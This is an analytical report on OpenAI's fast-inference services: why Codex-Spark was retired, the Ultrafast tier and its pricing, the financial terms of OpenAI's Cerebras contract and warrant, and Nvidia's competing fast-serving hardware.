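Much of the text is the model's reasoning, search commands, and reports from sub-agents to other models, none of which a person needs to read. That is why Vogel's and Liu's uses suited Codex-Spark so well. A person still has to check the final result, which takes the same time however fast the model wrote it.

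The hypothetical ten-call task took 78.3 seconds at 65 tokens per second, and 12.8 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second with reduced network overhead. If the results are equally good, checking them changes the comparison as follows:

| Time to check the result | Total with the slow model | Total with the fast model | Fast model quicker by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 s | 12.8 s | 6.1 times |
| 5 seconds | 83.3 s | 17.8 s | 4.7 times |
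| 30 seconds | 108.3 s | 42.8 s | 2.5 times |
| 5 minutes | 378.3 s | 312.8 s | 1.2 times |

Turing College advised developers to use Codex-Spark only for work they could check in less than 30 seconds. A developer can check a menu's new spacing at a glance but may need many minutes to check a change to password-handling code. A weaker model also makes more mistakes, so a careful developer would spend longer checking its work and lose some of the advantage shown in the table.

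People accounted for 64% of session time in the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected. The logs do not separate reading from thinking, typing or answering the phone, so they cannot show how much of that time was spent reviewing code. Collab365's *A 14x faster model tier is coming*, written in August for people who build small software products, argues that model speed is not their bottleneck. But it notes that slow models had shaped many products, some of which had to email users when a result was ready.

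OpenAI expected users to stay in control by interrupting or redirecting Codex-Spark while it worked, but the model's speed makes this harder. If a user needs one second to notice a mistake and press a key, the model can write another 1,000 tokens, more than twice what Codex models wrote in an average call. Interrupting makes sense in a job that lasts a minute or two, for example when the agent opens the wrong files. With a two-second edit, it is easier to let the model finish and then ask for a correction. Codex-Spark's tendency to make small edits probably did more to keep users in control, because it left them less to check.

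### A flagship model at 750 tokens per second

On August 13, 2026, OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, which ran its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras machines at up to 750 tokens per second. The advertised 14-fold speedup implies that the standard service generated about 54 tokens per second.

Ultrafast was slower than Codex-Spark, but users would hardly have noticed. The 4,000 tokens in the ten-call task take 5.3 seconds to write at Ultrafast's 750 tokens per second and 3.3 seconds at Codex-Spark's later speed of 1,200. The user waits two seconds longer but gets a far more capable model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model could also read images and had a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, eight times as large as Codex-Spark's. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether Ultrafast offered the full window.

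At first, OpenAI gave access only to a small group of companies that used its API. *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, OpenAI's sign-up page for other companies, says that capacity was limited and that OpenAI would choose customers partly by how well their work suited the service. OpenAI was looking for live or nearly live uses, such as voice assistants, online shopping, financial research and responses to security incidents.

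OpenAI's engineers used Ultrafast when one of their systems failed. The model read logs and staff discussions as the failure unfolded, suggested what to check next and helped prepare a repair. The engineers made the decisions and deployed the fix. OpenAI's researchers had often run a batch of experiments overnight and studied the results in the morning, but with Ultrafast they began to fit several rounds into one working day. In both cases, the model reads and writes a great deal but can give people a short answer, so how fast they read matters less.

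Faster answers also made it easier to concentrate. Er quotes Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher, who used to wait a couple of minutes for a task and now saw it finish before there was time to switch to something else. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street also said that developers could work with more focus. OpenAI and Cerebras chose these comments for their own announcements, so the comments are weak evidence of how a typical customer fared.

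### Speed as a paid setting

Developers had to switch to a weaker model to get Codex-Spark's speed, whereas a speed tier lets them keep the same model and pay more for faster answers. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says that developers using the API do this by changing a request's service tier setting to "fast" or "ultrafast".

For a time, Codex subscribers could use either Spark or Fast mode. According to *Speed*, a page in OpenAI's Codex manual, Fast mode ran GPT-5.4 at 1.5 times its normal speed and used credits twice as quickly. For the newer GPT-5.5, the same increase in speed took 2.5 times the credits.

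The API's Priority processing tier became Fast mode on July 30, 2026. Fast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*. OpenAI also committed to more than 80 tokens per second 99% of the time.

OpenAI did not publish a price for Ultrafast when it previewed the tier. By November 21, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed Ultrafast prices for newer models, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows prices per million output tokens, and input prices follow the same multiples.

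| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-6 Astra (November) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $20 | $50 | $40 |
| Fast | $40 | $100 | $80 |
| Ultrafast | No public price | $300 | $120 through February 2027, then $240 |

Customers pay these prices for speed, whichever chip provides it, since OpenAI also runs Ultrafast on Nvidia GPUs. For several models, OpenAI charges less for eligible background requests that can wait, taking 30% off the standard price if it has two hours to complete them and 40% off if it has eight.

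Whether Ultrafast is worth six times the price depends on how much the waiting costs. Suppose GPT-6 Astra writes the 4,000 tokens of the ten-call task at 65 tokens per second on the standard service and eight times as fast on Ultrafast, the highest ratio that Harris reports. The user then waits 54 seconds less and pays $1.20 instead of $0.20 for the output. That is about $67 extra per hour saved, plus the higher price of the input. This could be reasonable for a well-paid engineer who would otherwise sit idle, and cheap for a company whose website is down, but it makes no sense for an overnight job that nobody is waiting for.

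### The retirement

Sottiaux announced the retirement of Codex-Spark in a short post around September 11, saying that use of the model had kept falling, that OpenAI now had clearly better ones, and that it was time to make room for the future. One developer replied by asking what the model had been for.

The exact shutdown date is uncertain. 新智元 includes September 11 in a list of retirement dates, but its September 13 article puts the shutdown in the following week, as does 吕's September 12 article. September 11, a Friday, was probably the day of the announcement, and the model probably shut down in the week of September 14. LLM Reference, a model directory, lists GPT-6.1 Sol as OpenAI's recommended replacement.

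Codex-Spark lasted seven months, which was not unusually short for an OpenAI model in 2026. It outlasted both GPT-5.3-Codex, the model it came from, and the next generation, GPT-5.4. ChatGPT subscribers lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex on June 2, after less than four months, and to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on August 31.

*The June–July 2026 Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026) attributes the June retirements to GPT-5.2 accounting for less than 1% of use and to OpenAI wanting to simplify the set of models it kept running. OpenAI left Codex-Spark out of that round, perhaps because enough people still used it or because OpenAI made an exception for a preview on separate machines.

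Many developers never adopted Codex-Spark because it was a weak model. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.3-Codex in June, one subscriber in the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions* rejected Codex-Spark as a substitute. But weakness alone cannot explain why people used it less over time or why OpenAI retired it in September, because the model had been weak since February and had become about 30% faster in the meantime. Few people could use it at all, because OpenAI only ever offered the preview to Pro subscribers and a few API partners.

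Ultrafast plausibly explains OpenAI's plans, but not the fall in Codex-Spark's use. 吕 argues that Ultrafast made Codex-Spark unnecessary because a full flagship model now ran fast enough on the same hardware, and 新智元 also treats it as the deciding factor. But Ultrafast was open only to selected API customers, while nearly all of Codex-Spark's users were ChatGPT subscribers, so most of them could not have switched to Ultrafast.

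They had other models to switch to. By May, OpenAI's *Codex Models* recommended GPT-5.4 mini for lighter coding tasks and sub-agents, the jobs Vogel and Liu had given Codex-Spark. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes GPT-5.6 Luna, a later small model available in Codex on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. In the API, Luna cost $2.40 per million output tokens even in Fast mode, where OpenAI committed to more than 100 tokens per second. Luna was much slower than Codex-Spark but far better at coding, and as the earlier examples show, a tenfold difference in writing speed often makes a much smaller difference to how long a job takes.

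Scarce hardware may have affected the timing. 新智元 suggests that OpenAI wanted Codex-Spark's wafers for Ultrafast, which had more demand than capacity. Sottiaux did not give this as a reason, although "making room" could refer to machines as well as to the list of models. The idea is plausible because the weights stay in the chip's memory, so a model occupies its wafers even when nobody is using it, and each remaining user becomes more expensive to serve as others leave.

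But retiring a small model frees few machines for a large one. A model with 1.2 trillion weights at one byte each needs at least 28 wafers. If GPT-5.6 Sol was that size and each copy of Codex-Spark took up four wafers, OpenAI would have had to shut down at least seven copies of Codex-Spark to run one more of Sol. If few people used Codex-Spark, OpenAI may not have been running that many copies. OpenAI has not published how many wafers it assigned to Codex-Spark or how many people used it, so the size of this effect is unknown.

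Sottiaux's explanation fits the evidence best. Developers who wanted quality had stronger models from the start, and those who wanted a quick helper got better small models within months. Ultrafast then gave OpenAI a more valuable use for the wafers and removed the main reason to build a successor to Codex-Spark.

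## What OpenAI agreed to buy from Cerebras

OpenAI must buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras under a contract the companies signed in December 2025 and announced on January 14, 2026. Cerebras expects to install the capacity in stages from 2026 through 2028. OpenAI pays for the machines regardless of which model it runs on them, so retiring Codex-Spark did not reduce what it owes Cerebras.

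Many of the terms are public because Cerebras described the contract in the prospectus for its May 2026 stock market listing. OpenAI takes each stage for three or four years and can extend that to at most five, so it could use the last machines until 2033. OpenAI also has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts, which Cerebras would install by the end of 2030, bringing the total to 2 gigawatts.

Cerebras finds the data centers, installs the machines and runs them, and OpenAI uses them remotely. OpenAI has some choice in how the capacity is delivered and could take part of it as hardware instead. It starts paying when Cerebras delivers a stage of the capacity, and it pays whether or not it uses the machines (take-or-pay). It also reimburses certain data-center costs, such as rent and electricity. The companies agreed to design future models and Cerebras hardware to suit each other.

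### What a megawatt buys

Data-center companies measure a site's size in megawatts, the amount of electricity it can draw at any moment, because the power supply limits how many machines it can run. One megawatt is enough for 40 WSE-3s at 25 kilowatts each, and 750 megawatts are enough for 30,000. The number is lower if the same supply also has to power the cooling.

The unit suits a contract that spans several generations of chips, because Cerebras can supply newer machines in the later stages and OpenAI did not have to decide in 2025 which chip it would want in 2028.

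But the number of tokens a megawatt can produce depends on the model and how many users it serves at once. At 25 joules per token, as in the earlier example with three users, a megawatt produces 40,000 tokens per second. A flagship model spread over dozens of wafers would produce far fewer per megawatt if it served only a handful of users.

### Ten billion dollars or twenty

Press reports in January put the contract at more than $10 billion. When Cerebras filed to go public in April, the figure was more than $20 billion. In its first-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) repeated the higher figure, with the same 750 megawatts as in January. The accounts suggest that the January figure was too low, not that OpenAI had doubled its order.

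Cerebras reported that on December 31, 2025, two weeks before the announcement, it had $24.6 billion in revenue under contract but not yet earned, and it attributed a "significant amount" of this to OpenAI. If OpenAI's contract had been worth only $10 billion, other customers would have had to commit more than $14 billion to a company whose total revenue in 2025 was $510 million.

The reimbursed data-center costs might explain part of the difference, but they cannot explain all of it. The $24.6 billion includes these costs for the first 250 megawatts but not for the other 500, because Cerebras could not estimate those reliably. To account for a $10 billion gap, the costs would have to be $40 million for each of the first 250 megawatts, which is more than the contract's average price per megawatt.

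| Assumed value | Per megawatt | Per megawatt and year, four-year term | Per megawatt and year, three-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (January reports) | $13.3 million | $3.3 million | $4.4 million |
| $20 billion (prospectus) | $26.7 million | $6.7 million | $8.9 million |
| $24.6 billion (all contracted revenue) | $32.8 million | $8.2 million | $10.9 million |

The last row is too high for OpenAI's contract, since it includes other customers.

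At $20 billion, OpenAI pays about $760 to $1,010 an hour for each megawatt. Based on Kundu and colleagues' estimate of power use, a megawatt can run either 40 Cerebras wafers or 480 Nvidia B200s. Renting the B200s at the earlier price of $2.07 an hour each would cost $994 an hour. OpenAI therefore pays Cerebras roughly what it would cost to rent a megawatt of Nvidia chips.

This comparison is rough because the B200 price includes the building and electricity, while OpenAI may pay some of those costs on top of the $20 billion. It still suggests that tokens from Cerebras are expensive mainly because each megawatt serves fewer people, not because the machines are unusually expensive to rent.

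It also casts doubt on Kundu and colleagues' estimate of $5 million for a rack of two CS-3s. At that price, the machines for one megawatt would cost $100 million, nearly four times what OpenAI pays to use them for a whole term, so Cerebras must be able to build them for far less.

### A loan that Cerebras can repay in computing

Cerebras has to buy wafers, build machines and secure data centers before OpenAI pays for any capacity. At the end of 2025 it had about $1.3 billion in cash and securities, a small amount for a project of this size. In January 2026, OpenAI lent it about $1 billion at 6% interest.

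Cerebras begins repayment once it has delivered all of the first 250 megawatts. It repays in equal installments over three years and must finish by December 31, 2032. It can repay in cash or in computing capacity, hardware or services of the same value. OpenAI waives the interest on any amount not repaid in cash.

Suppose the monthly installment is $28 million and OpenAI's computing bill that month is $100 million. Cerebras can in effect subtract the installment, so OpenAI pays $72 million. Cerebras also saves the interest, which is about $60 million a year on the full loan.

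The loan then works like an advance payment for OpenAI. At $26.7 million per megawatt, $1 billion buys 37.5 megawatts for a full term, or 5% of the order.

OpenAI can take control of the loan money still in the bank and demand immediate repayment of the rest if the contract ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, or if certain other events occur.

That threat has become less serious. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) listed $736 million of the loan as a current liability, which it may have to settle within a year. But it also had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments, most of it from selling shares.

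### Shares for a few hundred dollars

With the contract, Cerebras gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price once certain conditions are met. It covers 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each, so OpenAI could buy them all for about $334. The shares carry no votes, but their owner can convert them into ordinary voting shares.

| What has to happen | Shares OpenAI can then buy | Part of the total |
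|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the loan | 4,459,337 | 13% |
| Cerebras' market value, based on a 30-day average share price, exceeds $40 billion, or OpenAI pays certain fees | 5,574,171 | 17% |
| Cerebras reaches agreed delivery dates for capacity, up to 2 gigawatts | 23,411,518 | 70% |

OpenAI met the loan condition in January. In July 2026 it acquired roughly 10 million shares, which matches the total of the first two rows, 10,033,508, so the condition on market value or fees had probably also been met by then.

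The stock-market listing made the $40 billion target much easier to reach. Cerebras' preliminary prospectus of May 4, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), gave an expected price of $115 to $125 a share. At $120, the company would have been worth about $27 billion. Nine days later it set the price at $185. With about 223 million shares outstanding after the sale, Cerebras needed a share price of $179 to be worth $40 billion, so the offering price put it above the target before trading began.

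The sale raised $6.4 billion. GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter* (2026) calls it the largest stock-market debut by a semiconductor company.

The warrant became far more valuable between the signing and the listing:

| Price per share | The 10.0 million shares acquired in July | All 33.4 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| $36.23 (private sale, September 2025) | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
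| $89.02 (private sale, January 2026) | $0.9 billion | $3.0 billion |
| $185 (public offering, May 2026) | $1.9 billion | $6.2 billion |

The private buyers received a different class of share with extra rights, so the first two rows are only approximate. The 10 million shares are about 4% of the company. The full warrant would be about 13%, but OpenAI gets the full warrant only if it uses its whole option and buys 2 gigawatts.

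### Why a supplier gives shares to its customer

The shares act as a discount that costs Cerebras no cash but leaves each of its other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Cerebras has not published how many shares OpenAI receives with each delivery. If the number is proportional to capacity, OpenAI will receive another 8.8 million shares for the committed 750 megawatts, for a total of 18.8 million, worth $3.5 billion at $185 each. That is a discount of about 17% on a $20 billion contract.

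This discount, unlike a price cut, grows if Cerebras does well, so OpenAI has a reason to help it succeed and to order more. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a similar agreement with Cerebras and is to receive a warrant to buy 2.7 million shares, though at $100 each. AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant as part of their chip contract.

Cerebras particularly needed a customer like OpenAI because 86% of its 2025 revenue came from two related organizations in Abu Dhabi, the technology group G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. OpenAI's large order made Cerebras look less dependent on them just before it went public.

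Cerebras subtracts the discount from its revenue. If a customer pays $100 and receives shares worth $10, Cerebras records revenue of $90. In the second quarter of 2026, it deducted $44 million for the warrants of all its customers and reported revenue of $180 million. It prefers a figure of $210 million, which adds back this deduction and excludes customers' reimbursements for data-center costs.

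### Is the deal circular?

Critics of AI finance object that a few companies lend to, invest in and buy from one another, so the same money can make several companies look successful. In the most criticized version, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products, so the supplier funds the increase in its own sales.

The Cerebras loan went in the opposite direction, from customer to supplier. OpenAI lent its own cash, and Cerebras has to deliver working machines in return. Selling all 10 million shares at the offering price would have raised $1.9 billion for OpenAI, less than a tenth of the $20 billion contract.

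The objection is stronger when applied to Cerebras' share price. OpenAI's order helped make Cerebras more valuable, and a higher market value entitled OpenAI to more shares. The loan also let OpenAI buy 4.5 million shares as soon as Cerebras received the money. Those shares were worth about $400 million at that month's private price, or 40% of the sum OpenAI had lent. An investor using the $20 billion to judge what customers will pay for fast computing would need to subtract the value of the shares first.

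Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had also personally invested in Cerebras years before the contract, so he stood to gain from the order. The size of his stake is hard to determine. The Cerebras prospectus lists all owners of more than 5% of the company's shares, and Altman is not among them. But 5% was worth about $1.7 billion at the offering price, so a smaller stake could still be very valuable.

### Exclusivity and missed deliveries

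The contract bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to named competitors of OpenAI, so those rivals cannot buy the same speed from Cerebras. Cerebras warns investors that such clauses could lose it business with leading AI companies and make it harder to find other customers.

Cerebras must deliver each stage by a set date, across a specified number of data centers, with a minimum capacity at each. The sites must also meet physical security and cybersecurity requirements. If Cerebras misses the dates or the service fails too often, OpenAI can cancel part or all of the contract. Smaller failures can lead to credits or refunds.

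Cerebras rents its data centers and warns that a landlord's delays may not release it from its obligations to customers. Any compensation it gets from the landlord may be less than what it owes those customers.

The leases are a risk for another reason: they last much longer than OpenAI's commitment. In March 2026 Cerebras signed a ten-year lease in Canada with minimum payments of about $2.2 billion. If a customer took capacity there for three years and then left, Cerebras would still have seven years of rent to pay. (The landlord bought $15 million of Cerebras shares at the same time, another small example of a business partner becoming a shareholder.)

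If OpenAI left the contract, it would keep the shares it had already bought under the warrant but lose the right to buy the rest. The warrant expires five business days after the last purchase commitment and payment obligation under the contract end, or on December 24, 2035, if that comes first.

### How delivery has gone

Cerebras began delivering capacity in January 2026. It had earned nothing from the contract in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI accounted for 34% of its revenue.

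That is still a small part of what the contract should eventually bring in. Cerebras had forecast revenue of about $215 million for the quarter, not counting warrant costs and reimbursements. If actual revenue was close to that, OpenAI's 34% share was around $73 million. At the prices calculated above, this would pay for an average of 33 to 44 megawatts, or about 5% of the order. The estimate could be quite wrong, since the first machines may be priced differently and the 34% may include reimbursed costs, but most of the capacity was clearly still to come.

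Data-center space is the main constraint. In August, Cerebras reported that it had more than 600 megawatts of capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. That capacity has to serve all its customers, but it is less than OpenAI's order alone, which Cerebras has until 2028 to finish delivering. Meanwhile, Cerebras rents capacity from other companies, which temporarily lowers its profit margin on cloud services, according to MarketBeat (2026).

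The supply of machines seems to be less of a problem. Cerebras planned to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026 and said it had secured the wafers it needed. Its machines also don't use some parts that are scarce across the industry, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But a finished machine can't bring in revenue until it is installed in a building with enough power and chilled water.

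Cerebras has also signed contracts with Microsoft and AWS, so it cannot work only for OpenAI. AWS will install Cerebras machines in its own data centers, so the AWS contract does not depend on how quickly Cerebras can find space.

In the second quarter of 2026, Cerebras's cloud revenue nearly quadrupled from a year earlier, to $126 million. The company had a net loss of $451 million, although $377 million of its costs were employee pay in shares, much of it triggered by its stock-market listing.

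Most of the money from existing contracts will arrive late. Applying the timetable in the prospectus to the $24.6 billion gives:

| Period | Share of contracted revenue | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 and 2027 | 15% | $3.7 billion |
| 2028 and 2029 | 43% | $10.6 billion |
| 2030 and later | 42% | $10.3 billion |

The company's own forecasts roughly fit the first row. It expected 2026 revenue of $880 million to $890 million, excluding warrant costs and reimbursements, and planned to more than triple that in 2027. Revenue for the two years would total at least $3.5 billion.

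By June 30, 2026, contracted revenue had risen slightly, to $25.4 billion. OpenAI had evidently not used its full option on 1.25 gigawatts by then, since doing so at the same price would have added about $33 billion.

### Can OpenAI pay?

On December 4, 2026, Cerebras' shares fell after a report that OpenAI was running behind its own revenue target. The shares had already fallen sharply in October. Investors had reason to worry, because a take-or-pay contract protects a supplier if the customer changes its plans, but not if the customer runs out of money.

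With all 750 megawatts in service, OpenAI would owe Cerebras about $5 billion to $6.7 billion a year, compared with roughly $300 million at the third-quarter rate. It must therefore find most of the money in the years ahead, while also paying its other chip suppliers. Missing one revenue target does not mean it will default on this contract, and its payments increase only as Cerebras delivers the capacity.

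If OpenAI stopped paying, Cerebras would keep the machines and could rent them to others, but it would still owe rent on the buildings. How much it recovered would depend on demand for fast computing at the time, and a crisis at OpenAI could easily coincide with weak demand elsewhere. The exclusivity clause might also rule out some of the most likely customers, unless it ended with the contract.

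## Whether it made OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia

Many observers saw the Cerebras contract as OpenAI's first step away from Nvidia. In a headline about its retirement, 吕 called Codex-Spark the first test product of OpenAI's "de-Nvidia-ization". Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, said his company had taken OpenAI's fast-inference business from Nvidia.

OpenAI gave a narrower reason for the deal in its January announcement, which Futuriom's *Cerebras Shares Soar in Chip IPO* (2026) quotes. It said it was adding Cerebras to its "mix of compute solutions" to make its AI respond faster. A month later, OpenAI called GPUs "foundational" to both training and inference. OpenAI had reason to be polite to Nvidia, since it still needed early deliveries and good prices, but its other orders were consistent with these statements.

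吕 claims that Codex-Spark was OpenAI's first model in regular service without Nvidia's GPUs. This can only be true of services OpenAI runs itself, because Microsoft was already running OpenAI models on AMD chips in its Azure cloud in 2024.

### Training, ordinary serving and fast serving

OpenAI needs chips to train models, to serve most of its users cheaply, and to serve a few of them very fast. A supplier can matter a lot for one of these jobs and very little for the others.

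The Cerebras deal did little to reduce OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia for training. OpenAI said the capacity was for low-latency inference, and it trained GPT-5.3-Codex on Nvidia systems. It probably trained Codex-Spark on them too, even though the model ran on Cerebras chips, since Cerebras delivered its first machines less than three weeks before the release.

In ordinary serving, cost per token matters most, and a wafer serves too few people at once to compete on cost. OpenAI's possible alternatives to Nvidia for this work are AMD's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and its own chip, which it is developing with Broadcom.

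Feldman's claim about fast serving is partly right. But OpenAI had no service that generated 1,000 tokens per second before Codex-Spark, so Cerebras mostly won new work and replaced few Nvidia chips. Nvidia lost a chance to grow for at least a few months.

### About 3% of the capacity OpenAI has announced

The 750-megawatt order is large for Cerebras but small for OpenAI. The table lists OpenAI's main chip agreements as the companies announced them in 2025 and early 2026. Any later revisions would change the totals.

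| Supplier | Announced capacity | Form of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts (September 2025) | Letter of intent |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chips (October 2025) | Term sheet |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts (October 2025) | Signed agreement, under which OpenAI earns AMD shares as it deploys the chips |
| Amazon | 2 gigawatts of Trainium (February 2026) | Signed agreement |
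| Cerebras | 0.75 gigawatts, with an option on 1.25 more | Signed take-or-pay contract |

The Cerebras share is

0.75 ÷ (10 + 10 + 6 + 2 + 0.75) = 2.6%.

The largest entries are the least certain, because a letter of intent does not oblige anyone to buy. In February 2026, when Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, the companies gave more specific figures of 3 gigawatts for inference and 2 for training. Counting only those 5 gigawatts for Nvidia raises the Cerebras share to 3.2%. If OpenAI also exercised its full option with Cerebras, the share would be 8%.

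Counting only the signed agreements gives about 9%, but that leaves out Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI already uses in large numbers through cloud companies.

OpenAI's cloud computing commitments, as first announced, were $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft and $138 billion to Amazon. The $20 billion for Cerebras is 2.8% of the total for all four companies. The table leaves out the cloud companies' megawatts because their data centers use largely Nvidia chips, and including them would count many chips twice.

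Cerebras probably supplies an even smaller share of OpenAI's tokens, because each megawatt of its capacity serves fewer people. Its share of fast inference is larger, because its 750 megawatts equal a quarter of the 3 gigawatts of Nvidia inference capacity announced in February, and only part of that Nvidia capacity will run at high speed.

### Nvidia buys its way into fast chips

On December 24, 2025, Groq, which makes SRAM-based chips, announced that Nvidia would license its technology. CNBC put the value at about $20 billion. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff moved to Nvidia, but Groq stayed in business. The license was not exclusive, so Groq could still sell its designs to others.

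Groq's chips, like those of Cerebras, keep a model's weights in on-chip memory, but each chip is ordinary-sized and holds much less, so a large model needs hundreds of them. In March 2026 Nvidia presented a rack of 256 Groq-designed chips with 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total, about as much as three WSE-3s.

This happened three weeks before the Cerebras contract became public and seven weeks before Codex-Spark appeared, so it could hardly have been a reaction to either. Nvidia may have known about OpenAI's talks with Cerebras, but it had a broader reason to act, because several companies were selling faster decode than a GPU could offer and Nvidia had no chip designed for that market.

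According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia had earlier planned to use the Rubin CPX, a GPU with cheaper memory, for prefill and ordinary Rubin GPUs for decode. Nvidia canceled the CPX.

### Ultrafast moves to Nvidia

Nvidia's GPUs also became much better at fast serving. Xie and colleagues compare a rack of GB300s, the latest Blackwell GPUs, with the older H100. The newer system produces 20 times as many tokens when each user gets 40 tokens per second, and 100 times as many when each user gets 120. The gain is greatest at high speed, where Cerebras had its advantage.

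On October 1, 2026, Harris announced on Nvidia's blog that GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode ran on Blackwell GPUs. The mode was advertised as up to eight times Astra's standard speed, compared with up to 14 times for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras. OpenAI did not give Astra's standard speed. If it is between 54 and 65 tokens per second, Ultrafast's top speed is 430 to 520. Writing the 4,000 tokens in the ten-call task would then take eight or nine seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for Sol on Cerebras.

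So Cerebras was probably still faster, but only by a few seconds on a task of that size. Far more people could use the Nvidia version, which OpenAI offered in the API and to eligible users of Codex and ChatGPT Work. Only selected companies had access to Sol on Cerebras.

OpenAI's own models did some of the tuning. Philippe Tillet, who leads inference at OpenAI, told Harris that Astra could write high-performance kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another. Better kernels help most at high speed, where the gaps between kernels waste the most time.

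Tillet credited Nvidia's tools and documentation with making the models so good at this. That gives Nvidia an advantage over suppliers whose chips are less well documented. In the longer run, though, a model that can write good kernels could adapt OpenAI's software to AMD's or Broadcom's chips, and the work of adapting it is one of the main obstacles to leaving Nvidia.

#### Which model ran on which chips

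Press reports named a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol. International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026) says that OpenAI had chosen Nvidia GPUs for the model's Ultrafast mode. 杨's *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”* says the same, citing CNBC.

According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol came out on September 29 and scored one point below Astra on the firm's index, at less than a quarter of the cost per task. Harris wrote two days after the release. The reporters may have confused the two models, or OpenAI may have used Nvidia chips for both, but Harris confirms the use of Nvidia chips only for Astra.

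OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on November 17 (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol*). It sells Ultrafast for GPT-6.2 Astra too, but has not said which chips run it.

| Ultrafast model | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Cerebras | Er and a customer whom OpenAI quotes |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | Nvidia Blackwell | Harris, with statements from two OpenAI staff |
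| GPT-6.1 Sol (October) | Nvidia, according to the press | Not confirmed by Nvidia's post |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Unknown | OpenAI names no chips |

The customer was Crepezzi of Jane Street, who credited Cerebras for the speed. OpenAI's developer guide says that all GPT-6 Astra users have access to Ultrafast, and that passage does not mention hardware either. OpenAI can change the chips behind Ultrafast, or use two kinds at once, without telling anyone.

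#### Why Astra might not have suited Cerebras

Supply is a likely reason for the choice. Astra's standard price per output token was two and a half times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Price is a weak guide to size, but if Sol has 1.2 trillion weights, as in the earlier example, and size scales with price, Astra would have 3 trillion. Storing them at one byte each would take at least 69 wafers, which together draw 1.7 megawatts.

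OpenAI was paying for an average of perhaps 33 to 44 megawatts of Cerebras capacity in the third quarter. All of it would have held 19 to 25 copies of Astra, each serving a handful of people at a time, with nothing left for Sol. That was too little for a service open to every API customer. Nvidia already had the machines in place. On September 7, the site that published 杨's article reported in a headline that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said Nvidia was behind Astra and 400,000 GPUs were about to go online. At 480 GPUs per megawatt, those GPUs would need about 830 megawatts, more than OpenAI's whole order from Cerebras.

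### The shares fall and Altman replies

Cerebras shares fell about 20% that week to their lowest level since the company went public in May. Investors feared that OpenAI was permanently moving its fast service to Nvidia. They may have expected the opposite, since the same site had reported on September 25 that OpenAI was considering a $500 subscription plan with its fastest service, possibly run on Cerebras machines.

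Altman responded on X on October 2 that Cerebras was "a close partner" and that the two companies were working together on speed. He did not mention Ultrafast or promise to run any particular model on Cerebras. Cerebras's shares rose by as much as 9.5% the following Monday, according to International Business Times. A gain of that size after a 20% loss would still leave the shares about 12% below their starting price.

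杨 reports that analysts at the bank Citi thought it was too early to conclude much from the choice of chips and left their revenue forecasts through 2028 unchanged. They expected the leading AI companies to launch new models on their in-house chips first and move them to outside suppliers or Cerebras' cloud later. GPT-5.6 Sol loosely fits that pattern, because OpenAI was already selling it at standard speed when the Cerebras version appeared.

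The contract supports Citi's forecast better than this argument does. OpenAI has to pay for the capacity whichever chips run Astra, so the decision did not reduce the payments Cerebras could expect through 2028. It matters more after 2028, because OpenAI has less reason to take up its option on another 1.25 gigawatts if Nvidia's chips are fast enough for most customers. Citi's own warning was about Cerebras's profit margin, which was still falling.

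### How Nvidia and Cerebras divide a request

Two months later, on December 1, 2026, rivals Nvidia and Cerebras announced a multiyear collaboration on disaggregated inference, in which one kind of machine handles prefill and another handles decode. They did not disclose the financial terms, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026).

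Suppose a coding agent sends a request with 96,300 tokens of context, the median that Xie and colleagues found. The request first reaches Dynamo, Nvidia's free, open-source scheduling software. Dynamo looks for GPUs that still hold the KV cache from earlier in the conversation, because those GPUs only need to process the new text. If none do, it chooses a group of GPUs with spare capacity.

Those GPUs sit in a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that work as one system. They process the prompt and build the KV cache. For the earlier example model with 20 billion active weights, eight GPUs would need at least 0.1 seconds to process a prompt of this length. At 100 kilobytes per token, the cache would take up 9.6 gigabytes.

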